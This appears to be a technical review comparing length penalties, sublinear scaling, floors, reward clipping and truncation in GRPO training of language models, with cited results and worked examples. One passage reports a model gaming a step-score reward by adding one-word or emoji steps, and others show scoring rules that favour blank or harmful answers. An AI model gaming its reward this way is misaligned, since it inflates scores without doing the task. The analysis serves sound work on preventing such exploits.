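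### Linear penalties that did not cause a collapse

Penalizing the length of wrong answers doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about recordings, with groups of eight answers and Gemini-3.1-Pro as the judge. Their reward adds up correctness, formatting, a rubric score for the reasoning, and a linear length term that applies to both right and wrong answers. They report that the reasoning settled at a stable length, without collapsing or growing indefinitely.

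The way the rubric is built may explain this. For each group, the judge compares the eight answers and writes new criteria, including negative ones. The method then drops every criterion on which all eight answers got the same verdict, and the judge gives the rest new weights that add up to 1.

Dropping a tied criterion changes nothing by itself, because GRPO would cancel it anyway, but the new weights do matter. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and eight of them are tied. Before the change, meeting one of the other two is worth 0.1. Afterwards, if the judge weights those two equally, meeting one is worth 0.5, so differences in quality count five times as much relative to length. The new criteria also make it less likely that all eight answers get the same total.

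Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) also applied a linear length penalty to both right and wrong answers in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, making it stronger for problems the model usually solved. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained for long reasoning. Their best version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

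Here a length penalty helped a model that was still learning, although the intuition behind Dai and colleagues' switch is that such penalties should wait until a model can reason well. On AIME 2025, however, the same model's accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%, so shortening its output lowered accuracy on this harder test.

### Is the penalty to blame, or the training algorithm?

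*DLER*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, argues that the training algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty. It studies truncation, which gives a reward of 0 to any answer over a length limit, and identifies three problems with it.

Truncation makes advantages noisier, which the researchers say biases GRPO's estimates. At the start of training, the variance of the advantages was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Under standard GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers became shorter. When the researchers used the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up about 3% better at a similar length.

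The same change would also shrink the advantages that a linear penalty produces in a tied group. If the batch had a standard deviation of 0.4, the eight advantages in the example would range from +0.075 to −0.1 instead of from +1.5 to −2. This only works while other groups in the batch have varied scores, because if nearly all groups tie, the batch's standard deviation becomes tiny too.

The second problem is entropy collapse, in which the model's choice of words becomes too predictable for it to try different lines of reasoning. GRPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so with a limit of 20%, a probability of 1% can only rise to 1.2% before the token's gradient disappears. Only about 1% of tokens hit the limits, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit kept these words in the updates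 and made output more varied again.

The third problem is sparse reward. Under truncation, the model learns nothing from groups in which all answers score 0 or all score 1. The researchers discarded these groups and sampled other problems until the batch was full. Without this step, answers stayed at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000, because easy problems dominated the training. With all three changes, the model recovered its original accuracy with answers more than 70% shorter.

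With a linear penalty, groups whose answers tie on quality produce a strong training signal, but it only reflects length. A developer who wants to discard these groups has to check for ties in the quality scores, because the total rewards differ whenever the lengths do. Discarding them also removes the groups in which every answer is good, where shortening is safest.

Lee and colleagues blame the reward, while Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the algorithm. In a tied group, the full-sized signal requires both a length term in the reward and division by a standard deviation that comes only from that term, so changing either one helps.

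Training can also collapse without a length penalty. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO on four problems it could never solve. Every answer scored 0, so every advantage was 0, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still influenced training. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer. The researchers think this happened because short answers drift less. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments with factual questions, the same kind of penalty had kept answers from becoming too short, but it can shorten them when quality scores can't counteract it.

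Software can cause similar failures. In preliminary runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues saw length and test scores fall together when they made many updates on each batch of sampled answers, but not when they made one. One of their runs with a length penalty also failed when the sampling and training programs began to assign different probabilities to the same tokens. An identical second run succeeded, so a single collapsed run is weak evidence against a reward formula.

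### What averaging over tokens adds

Original GRPO averages the loss within each answer, which adds to the pressure towards short answers. In the tied group of eight, each token of the 200-token answer gets a weight of 1.5/200, or 0.0075, and each token of the 900-token answer gets −2/900, or −0.0022. The push towards each token of the short answer is more than three times as strong as the push away from each token of the long one, although the long answer's advantage is larger in magnitude.

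Even without a length penalty, this averaging favours short right answers and long wrong ones. A length penalty adds to the bias towards short right answers and, if it applies to wrong answers, counteracts the bias towards long wrong ones.

Fatemi and colleagues accept the direction of this bias but dispute the usual explanation. They point out that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum, so its total weight doesn't shrink. Their explanation focuses on the token that ends an answer. A negative advantage makes that token less likely, so the model tends to keep writing, while a positive advantage makes the model more likely to stop there.

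The size of the effect depends on how much the lengths vary. Nohara and colleagues found that averaging within each answer made training unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the standard deviation of the lengths for a single prompt was 1.1 times the mean. Training with the same averaging was stable for a distilled DeepSeek model, where the standard deviation was 0.45 times the mean.

Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes both the division by the answer's own length and the division by the standard deviation. Averaging over all the tokens in a group also gives every token the same divisor, but it keeps the division by the standard deviation, so the shortest answer in the tied group would still get an advantage of +1.5.

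Without the two divisions, the size of the penalty matters again. The advantages in the tied group run from +0.03 to −0.04, and a penalty a hundred times smaller shrinks them by the same factor. An extra rubric point can then easily outweigh the penalty for a few hundred extra tokens. But among answers with the same score, the shortest still has the highest advantage.

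## Does sublinear scaling with a floor work better?

Sublinear scaling makes the effect of length grow more slowly than length, for example with its square root. A floor is a length below which the length term stops changing. Developers can use both in a divisor for an answer's points or in a penalty subtracted from the reward, with very different effects on short answers. No published experiment seems to have tested a square-root divisor or a divisor with a floor. Several have tested penalties that are small or zero for short answers, mostly with good results, but nearly all of these experiments used problems that a program can check.

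### Between fixed-maximum and per-length scoring

Write n for the number of sentences in an answer, n₀ for the floor and γ for an exponent between 0 and 1:

score = net points / max(n, n₀)^γ

Setting γ to 0 gives fixed-maximum scoring, and setting it to 1 with no floor gives per-length scoring. With γ = 1/2, an answer four times as long needs twice as many points to get the same score.

The table assumes that each sentence earns 0.3 net points on average.

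| Exponent γ | 3 sentences, no floor | 3 sentences, floor of 8 | 12 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Per-length scoring gives both answers 0.30, although the long one earned four times as many points. The floor lowers the short answer's score to 0.11, because the formula now divides its 0.9 points by 8 instead of 3.

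If each sentence loses 0.3 points on average, all these numbers become negative. With γ = 1 and the floor, the short answer gets −0.11 and the long one −0.30, whereas without the floor they would tie. The floor therefore stops short answers from gaining an advantage when sentences gain points on average, but it favours short answers when sentences lose points on average. Favouring them is right only if the faults are real.

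A floor of 8 sentences isn't always high enough. In the running example, the 12-sentence answer has 10 net points and the 3-sentence answer has 9. With this floor, the short answer wins by 1.13 to 0.83 with γ = 1 and by 3.18 to 2.89 with γ = 1/2. The long answer only wins once the floor reaches 11 with γ = 1, or 10 with γ = 1/2.

The exponent also determines which sentences are worth keeping. Above the floor, an extra sentence raises the score if it earns more than about γ times the answer's average per sentence. Suppose an answer's three sentences earn 4, 3 and 2 points. Under per-length scoring, cutting it down to its first sentence raises the score. With a square root and no floor, removing the third sentence lowers the score from 5.20 to 4.95, and removing the second lowers it to 4. A square root also weakens the incentive to pad a bad answer, but doesn't remove it. If an answer has lost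 3.6 points over 12 sentences, adding 12 that neither earn nor lose points raises its score from −1.04 to −0.73.

The best argument for γ = 1/2 may be that it makes the scores of short and long answers equally noisy. If faults occur independently, the standard deviation of the total points grows with the square root of the number of sentences, and a square-root divisor cancels that growth. Per-length scoring makes scores noisier for short answers, while fixed-maximum scoring makes them noisier for long ones.

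In GRPO, when every answer in a group is at or below the floor, they all have the same divisor, which cancels out. The rule then behaves like fixed-maximum scoring, and the divisor stops rewarding further cuts. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer could also set a different floor for each prompt. For example, a question about a dose could have a lower floor than a request for a care plan, which needs more sentences.

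Credit for absence doesn't cancel out in groups with answers on both sides of the floor. If scores are divided by the square root of the sentence count, with a floor of 8 sentences, ten points of credit become 3.5 for an answer with 8 or fewer sentences and 2.9 for one with 12.

The experiment that comes closest to testing this family is Lee and colleagues' run with the ReCut reward, which gives a correct answer 1 divided by its length in tokens. This is equivalent to γ = 1 with no floor and a single point to earn, so halving the length of a correct answer doubles this part of its reward. At step 400, accuracy on MATH-500 was still 87.6%, with answers of 2,487 tokens, but the run later collapsed. The collapse is a reason to avoid dividing the reward by length without a floor, but the experiment doesn't show what a square root or a floor would have done.

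### A square-root penalty is hardest on short answers

Square-root and logarithmic penalties discourage extra sentences most when an answer is short. If the developer subtracts k√n from the reward, where n is the number of sentences, an extra sentence lowers the reward by about k/(2√n), which is 0.29k at 3 sentences and 0.14k at 12. If a linear penalty deducts the same amount for an extra sentence at 12 sentences, the square-root penalty deducts twice as much as the linear one at 3. A logarithmic penalty deducts four times as much for an extra sentence at 3 sentences as at 12.

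GRPO doesn't correct this. The table uses the earlier group of eight answers with equal quality scores. In that group, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty but keeps its shape.

| Tokens | Linear | Square root | Square root, floor of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +1.50 | +1.75 | +0.55 |
| 400 (three answers) | +0.50 | +0.43 | +0.55 |
| 500 (two answers) | 0 | −0.10 | +0.55 |
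| 700 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.98 |
| 900 | −2.00 | −1.82 | −2.29 |

The square root gives the shortest answer an even larger advantage than the linear penalty does. With a floor at 500 tokens, six of the eight answers tie, and the 200-token answer gains nothing over the 500-token ones. Once all eight are under 500 tokens, the penalty has no effect. But small differences just above the floor still matter too much. If seven answers are under the floor and the eighth is five tokens over it, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65.

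### Penalties with a free allowance

The closest published match to a sublinear penalty with a floor comes from Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix and extend software. A run that passes all the tests earns 1 if the model wrote at most N tokens. Beyond that it earns

1 − α · ln(n/N)

where n is the number of tokens the model wrote, including its reasoning. Each doubling beyond the allowance costs the same amount, about 0.07 if α is 0.1. Failed runs earn 0 whatever their length, and a run that solves the task but hits a limit on time, turns or tokens earns 0.5.

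Kim and colleagues also discard every group whose runs all passed or all failed, and they check for this before applying the length penalty. The penalty is therefore never the only source of reward differences within a group. In a group where half the runs pass, a penalty of 0.07 changes the advantage by only about 0.14, while passing instead of failing changes it by about 2.

Kim and colleagues, who used no judge-based rewards, added the penalty in the third of five training rounds because reasoning kept getting longer and models with very long runs were harder to improve further. Token use grew more slowly than in training without the penalty, and they saw no noticeable loss of performance. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth. That rise can't be attributed to the penalty,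 because each round also brought new training tasks.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, set the allowance relative to the other answers in the group. The published version, *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), calls the method a lazy length penalty. It applies only to right answers, and only while accuracy in the current batch is close to the best so far, within five percentage points in the logic experiment. A right answer gets a bonus of 0.5 if it is at most a set number of tokens longer than the shortest right answer. Otherwise the bonus is

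0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

so the longest right answer gets −0.5. With an allowance of 200 tokens and right answers between 400 and 1,400 tokens, a 600-token answer gets the full 0.5 and a 601-token answer gets 0.30. After that drop, the bonus falls in a straight line.

This allowance protects answers close in length to the shortest correct one, but it isn't strictly a floor because it shifts with that answer's length. If the model guesses a right answer in 100 tokens, the penalty for that group starts above 300 tokens. There is no length penalty when all the right answers are within 200 tokens of each other, whereas a linear penalty in GRPO would amplify the tiny differences between them.

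In the table, "early penalty" is a linear length reward from the developers of Kimi k1.5, who used it only after ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues applied it from the start. Each cell gives average accuracy and average length in tokens at the last training step.

| Training problems | No length term | Early penalty | Lazy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79% / 2,632 | 9% / 33 | 93% / 535 |
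| Maths, DeepScaleR | 47.2% / 3,072 | 0% / 9 | 48.0% / 1,700 |
| Maths, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% / 840 | 0% / 8 | 42.9% / 670 |
| Maths, SimpleRL | 42.2% / 791 | 0.1% / 9 | 43.9% / 620 |

On the logic puzzles, Yuan and colleagues also varied the allowance. Answers were shorter and less accurate with no allowance, while allowances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked well. Removing the accuracy condition also hurt performance. This is good evidence that some allowance helps and that its exact size matters little, at least for logic puzzles. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method suits tasks with long reasoning and a short definite answer, and may not suit creative writing. A reply to a medical question is also closer to writing than to a puzzle, because much of its content depends on its length.

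A length rule can also penalize brevity directly. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares the length of each generated message with that of a reference message and applies no penalty within a band around the reference length. Outside the band, the penalty grows linearly up to a cap, with a larger weight for messages that are too short. This method needs a reference of suitable length for every prompt, which rubric training often lacks.

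### ACOER's logarithmic bonus

ACOER, the method that Lee and colleagues designed after their collapse experiments, also uses a logarithm but bends the curve the other way. A right answer of length ℓ earns 1 plus a weight times

log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B)) / log 6

where B is a token budget. The bonus is 1 at zero length, 0.70 at half the budget and 0 at the full budget. An extra token costs six times as much near the budget as near zero, so most of the pressure falls on long answers. Wrong answers get no length term.

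Penalties described as sublinear can be steepest at different answer lengths. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) uses that term for its factor √(1 − L/Lmax), which is nearly flat for short answers and steep near the maximum length. A penalty of k√n is instead steepest for short answers and flattens as they get longer.

ACOER's budget is 85% of a moving average of the lengths of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The minimum keeps the budget from shrinking indefinitely, but shorter answers still get a larger bonus. With a budget of 512, a 100-token answer gets a bonus of 0.90 and a 400-token answer gets 0.41. The formula also fails for long answers, because the expression inside the logarithm reaches zero at 1.2 times the budget, only 2% above the average length. The code therefore presumably gives every answer over the budget the same bonus.

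The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02 and stays between 0.01 and 0.5. Each adjustment raises it by 2% while accuracy holds up and lowers it by 5% when accuracy has fallen by two points or more. This safeguard reduces the pressure to shorten only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because when all the answers in a group are right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

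The results were nevertheless good. The last column shows the one run with a linear bonus for right answers that had not collapsed.

| Test | Before training | ACOER | Linear bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.4% / 2,134 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 78.1% / 3,509 | 70.9% / 4,149 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 36.7% / 8,922 | 10.0% / 8,191 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 55.3% / 5,177 | 33.2% / 4,767 |

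At similar lengths, ACOER was more accurate on all four tests, though its gain over the untrained model on AIME 2025 is only two problems out of thirty. It shortened answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems by 79% with no loss of accuracy. It shortened answers to the hardest problems by 53%, and accuracy on those fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

These results come from a single training run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Since one of two runs with the linear bonus also avoided collapse, a single stable run doesn't establish that ACOER is safe. It is also unclear how much the logarithm contributed, rather than the moving budget and the adjustable weight.

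### GR³ divides the score by relative length

None of these rules carries over directly to a rubric, because they need to know which answers are right. Li and colleagues proposed GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling) for rewards that can take any value from 0 to 1:

new reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

In GR³ with α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The curve is steepest for short answers, as with a square-root penalty. In a group with an average of 7.5 sentences, an extra sentence lowers the reward nearly twice as much at 3 sentences as at 12. GR³ has no floor, but it protects against empty answers by multiplying the reward by the length factor, so an answer with a reward of 0 gains nothing from being short.

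Li and colleagues chose the largest α for which an answer with the group's top reward and average length almost always stays at or above the group's mean. This condition can't hold when every answer in a group has the top reward but the lengths differ, so they discarded those groups. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for mathematics and code, and Qwen3-8B for chat. Each table cell gives the score and the number of tokens.

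| Test | Before training | GRPO alone | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 / 13,213 | 57.1 / 11,079 | 60.1 / 7,923 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1 / 3,994 | 92.1 / 5,006 | 94.0 / 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 / 11,496 | 42.4 / 10,956 | 41.6 / 7,504 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |

For chat, the training reward came from a model that gives each answer one overall score, without a rubric. Li and colleagues put that score through an S-shaped curve, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

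They needed this because GR³ favors longer answers when rewards are negative. It divides each reward by a factor that grows with length, which brings a negative reward closer to zero. For example, with α = 0.33 and an average length of 7.5 sentences, a 3-sentence answer that scores −0.30 gets −0.27, while a 12-sentence answer with the same score gets −0.20. Rubrics with negative criteria can easily produce negative scores.

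Credit for absence keeps the scores from going negative, but it weakens GR³'s protection against empty answers. The table shows the results of applying GR³ with α = 0.33 to the three answers in the running example, which average 5 sentences.

| Answer | Advantage without GR³ | GR³, HealthBench formula | GR³, with credit for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sentences | +0.82 | +0.38 | −0.47 |
| 3 sentences | +0.59 | +0.99 | +1.39 |
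| Blank | −1.41 | −1.37 | −0.92 |

The two scoring formulas give the same advantages without GR³, but with GR³ the credit makes the best answer's advantage negative, so training would discourage that answer. The blank answer keeps its full third of a point because its length is zero, and it would outscore the 12-sentence answer if α were above 0.42. A developer who combines GR³ with negative criteria therefore has to choose the zero point of the scale carefully.

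### Length control with a judge

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GR³ causes such reversals. The researchers applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to stored groups of answers from training on writing, instruction following and decision support, and counted the advantages that changed sign. The rate was 18.6% with scores from a rubric judge, 11.5% with a judge that gave one overall score, and 5.1% with a learned reward model. When the researchers reduced the same scores to pass or fail, all three rates fell below 1%. Scores from judges often differ only slightly within a group, so a modest length factor can outweigh the difference in quality. Good results on mathematics, where the reward is 0 or 1, are therefore weak evidence that GR³ works with a rubric.

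Weng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ at several strengths, using the learned reward model, and compared it with their own method, QGLAS (Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping). The table shows how much shorter the answers were than after training on quality alone, and how much of the benchmark improvement from quality-only training remained.

| Strength | GR³: shorter by | GR³: improvement kept | QGLAS: shorter by | QGLAS: improvement kept |
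|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 17% | 94% | 14% | 111% |
| Main comparison | 33% | 76% | 32% | 102% |
| Strongest | 49% | 45% | 46% | 74% |

GR³ reduced quality here, unlike in Li and colleagues' results. Even the strongest setting passed Li and colleagues' rule for choosing α in at least 99.9% of groups, so the rule isn't a reliable safeguard. But the two chat experiments are hard to compare. Li and colleagues used an α of 0.00133, about 75 times smaller than the weakest setting in the retest. Such a small α probably shortened answers because their rewards were often nearly tied and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified the small differences that remained. Weng and colleagues had turned that division off.

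To test whether the reversals mattered, they trained three more models with GR³ and corrected only the advantages that had changed sign. Setting those to zero kept 87% of the improvement instead of 76%, with answers about equally short. The reversals therefore explain only part of the lost improvement.

QGLAS avoids these problems by computing the advantages from quality alone and adding the length term afterwards. Only answers with a positive advantage can get a bonus, and only if they are shorter than the average for those answers. The bonus grows as the answer gets shorter, but stops growing at half that average length, which acts as a kind of floor. The bonus also shrinks when the good answers differ clearly in quality.

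In the running example under GRPO, the 3-sentence answer's advantage rises from +0.59 to about +1.26 at the main setting, while the others stay at +0.82 and −1.41. The short answer still overtakes the slightly better long one, but training still reinforces both. Credit for absence makes no difference, because it rescales every quantity in the formula by the same factor. Negative scores cause no problems either, because QGLAS uses only differences between scores.

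Weng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with QGLAS on scores from the rubric judge. Its answers were 28% shorter than after training on the rubric scores alone, and its average benchmark score was almost the same (26.98 compared with 27.02). This is the most relevant result for rubric training, but it is weak evidence for the floor because fewer than 1% of the answers that got a bonus were short enough to reach it. The experiment also didn't vary the share of negative criteria. If most long answers lose more points than they earn under a rubric, a blank answer can have a positive advantage before any length term applies, and QGLAS would leave that advantage positive.

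## What does clipping the reward fix, and what does it hide?

Reward clipping sets a lower limit, an upper limit or both, and replaces any reward beyond a limit with that limit. This restricts how much a model can gain or lose from an extreme score, but it also erases the differences between answers whose rewards fall beyond the same limit.

### Rewards, ratios and gradients

PPO and GRPO already include a different kind of clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability (the probability ratio). Most training programs also clip gradients. If the combined gradient exceeds a set size, the program scales it down without changing its direction. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, uses both, with a ratio limit of 0.2 and a maximum gradient size of 1.0.

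Ratio clipping and gradient clipping don't change an answer's reward or advantage. If a scoring rule rewards blank answers too highly, the model still moves towards them, but in smaller steps. Reward clipping, however, can change which answer training favours.

### A lower limit of zero

Suppose the model in the running example also writes a harmful 12-sentence answer that earns 4 points and loses all 10 points from the negative criteria. The answer scores −0.30 on the HealthBench formula. Clipping at zero raises its score to 0, the same as the blank answer's.

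| Answer | Score | GRPO advantage | Clipped score | GRPO advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sentences | 0.50 | +1.02 | 0.50 | +1.10 |
| 3 sentences | 0.45 | +0.87 | 0.45 | +0.89 |
| Blank | 0 | −0.49 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 12 sentences, harmful | −0.30 | −1.40 | 0 | −1.00 |

With clipping, training discourages the harmful answer less and the blank answer more. Discouraging blank answers more can be useful on hard prompts. If seven of eight answers score −0.30 and the eighth is blank, the blank one gets an advantage of +2.65 without clipping, so the model learns to leave answers blank. With clipping, all eight answers tie and the model learns nothing from the group.

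Clipping the reward at zero also makes risky answers more attractive. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of scoring +0.30 or −0.30. Its average reward is 0 without clipping, the same as a blank answer, but 0.15 with clipping. This offsets some of the advantage that short answers get from having fewer chances to trigger negative criteria, but it does so by ignoring any harm that would take the score below zero. An answer already at zero can add more dangerous advice without lowering its reward, and a model that goes from five dangerous recommendations to one may get no credit.

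Clipping is another case in which GRPO no longer cancels the credit for absence. With that credit, the harmful answer scores 4/30, or 0.13, and the blank one scores 0.33, so a lower limit of zero changes neither score. To get the same result as in the table, the developer would have to set the limit at 0.33, and the required limit changes with each rubric's share of negative points.

### An upper limit

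Per-length scoring gave the long answer in the running example 0.83 points per sentence and the short one 3, and cutting the short answer to its first sentence raised its score to 4. An upper limit of 0.8 removes the reward for cutting, because all three versions score 0.8, but it gives the model no reason to keep the other sentences. With a limit of 3.5, the long and short answers would no longer tie, but cutting the short answer to one sentence would again raise its score, from 3 to 3.5.

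When every answer in a group has the same clipped score, the other terms in the reward determine the advantages. Suppose eight harmful answers all score below zero. If the developer clips the scores at zero and then subtracts a length penalty, GRPO amplifies the differences in length and reinforces the shortest harmful answer. If the developer subtracts the penalty before clipping, all eight rewards are zero and length has no effect.

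An early upper limit on rewards was meant to prevent padding. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on mathematics with a reward for the right answer plus a score for each solution step. Another model scored the steps and gave even useless ones positive scores. One trained model added steps containing a single word or an emoji, and scored a total of 146 points on one problem.

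The researchers changed the score r of each step to

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets 0 and a useless one that scores 0.13 gets −0.67. Padding can no longer raise the total, but neither can a good step. Each additional step can only lose points, as with a rubric that has only negative criteria. The reward for the right answer gives the model a reason to write any steps at all.

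Their other remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and ignores the last step. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total reward equals the first step's score no matter how many steps follow. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus step scores (after the first of five passes through the data) | 11.2% |
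| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus both remedies | 31.4% |

Clipping therefore prevented the damage, but the step scores added less than a point to what the model learnt from right answers alone.

### Clipping only the length bonus

A developer can also clip the length term and leave the quality score alone. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, did this on problems where at least 75% of a group's answers were right. A right answer scores 1 plus

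(average length − its length) / 500

with the second term limited to between −0.5 and 1. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward long answers, but the paper's description and results fit this version.) Every right answer therefore scores at least 0.5 and beats a wrong one, which scores 0. Without the lower limit, a right answer more than 500 tokens above the average would score below a wrong one.

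The upper limit offers less protection. Being 2,000 tokens below the average earns no more than being 500 below it, but the average falls as the model learns, so the incentive to shorten further always remains. The limits also don't stop GRPO from amplifying small differences in length, because neither limit applies when all the lengths are close to the average.

On four mathematics tests, the clipped bonus reduced the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 6,057 tokens to 4,492. A run with the same 8,192-token cap on training answers but no bonus reduced it only to 5,719. Mu and colleagues report little loss of accuracy, but they chose the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than one point in validation. They also stopped after 400 updates because, even with clipping, further training hurt performance. With a 4,096-token cap, the bonus lowered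 average accuracy from 62.8% to 60.8%.

### Cutting answers off

In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to every answer cut off at 4,000 tokens and combined this truncation with their changes to the training algorithm. The lengths in the table are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Average tokens | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 84.3% → 87.0% | 29.8% → 34.4% |
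| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% |

They also tried three more elaborate length penalties with the same algorithm, which gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none produced answers both shorter and more accurate. Truncation also required the least computation to train with, because the model never has to finish an overlong answer. Truncation was less successful on an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose answers shrank by about 55% while its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers blame the public training data, which they consider too easy for that model.

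Giving truncated responses a reward of 0 suits mathematics because the result comes at the end, so an unfinished solution usually has no answer to check. But advice about a burn can be useful even if it breaks off after ten sentences. A judge could still score those sentences, whereas a reward of 0 would treat them the same as an empty response.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, use a gentler rule. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly until it reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, and one that finishes exactly at the limit scores 0, which is still better than any wrong answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a variant with a minimum that keeps the penalty from reducing the reward to zero.

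Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and added their changes one at a time:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leaving cut-off answers out of the loss | 36% |
| Higher upper limit on the probability ratio | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens | 42% |
| Discarding groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

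The gradual penalty came with a three-point gain, although its contribution might have been different if the changes had been made in another order. For the last change, *DAPO* ignored length when looking for tied groups, as in *FrogNano*.

The first change, leaving overlong answers out of the loss, is more controversial. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that it gives the model no reason to avoid such answers. The excluded answers still affect the group's average, because the algorithm computes the advantages before excluding them. According to documentation that kalomaze quotes, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, didn't exclude overlong answers. kalomaze also describes a Hugging Face project that did exclude them, in which test scores fell while rewards rose, but concedes that too many other factors could explain this.

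### Are length thresholds immune to collapse?

Lee and colleagues state that penalties with a simple length threshold are stable even when they apply to wrong answers. They argue that one more token usually doesn't change such a penalty, so its derivative with respect to length is zero almost everywhere and the feedback that causes collapse can't form.

The argument fails because policy gradient methods never differentiate the reward. They use it only to set how strongly to reinforce the sampled tokens. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is just as flat, yet models learn from it. Lee and colleagues' own proof of collapse compares the rewards of two sampled answers, which can also differ when a threshold is applied.

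In the earlier group of eight equally good answers, which had between 200 and 900 tokens, six would get a bonus for staying within 500 tokens. However small the bonus, those six would get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two would get −1.73. Such a threshold therefore favors shorter answers whenever a group has answers on both sides of it.

A fixed threshold has an advantage over a linear penalty because, as with a floor, the pressure to shorten answers stops once all the answers in a group are within the limit. That should make answers much less likely to shrink to a few dozen tokens, but it doesn't protect accuracy. The paper doesn't clearly test the claim either, since none of the nine reward formulas it lists uses a length threshold.

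Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *GDPO*. They gave one point for a right answer and one point for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, so a long right answer and a short wrong one both scored 1. They compared GRPO with their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of answers over the limit.

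| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

The smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its rate of correct answers dropped. Under GRPO, that rate recovered somewhat, then began to fall again after about 400 steps, which the researchers call a partial training collapse. The longest answers in each batch were getting longer at that point, so this wasn't a length collapse, but it contradicts the claim that thresholds make training stable. GRPO still improved the accuracy of all three models on three of the other four tests.

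The 4,000-token limit alone can't explain the loss on AIME, because the same 1.5-billion-parameter model improved to 34.4% with that limit in *DLER*. One likely reason for the difference is that short wrong answers received no reward in *DLER*, although the two experiments also normalised rewards differently.

Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, but more answers exceeded the limit (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO).

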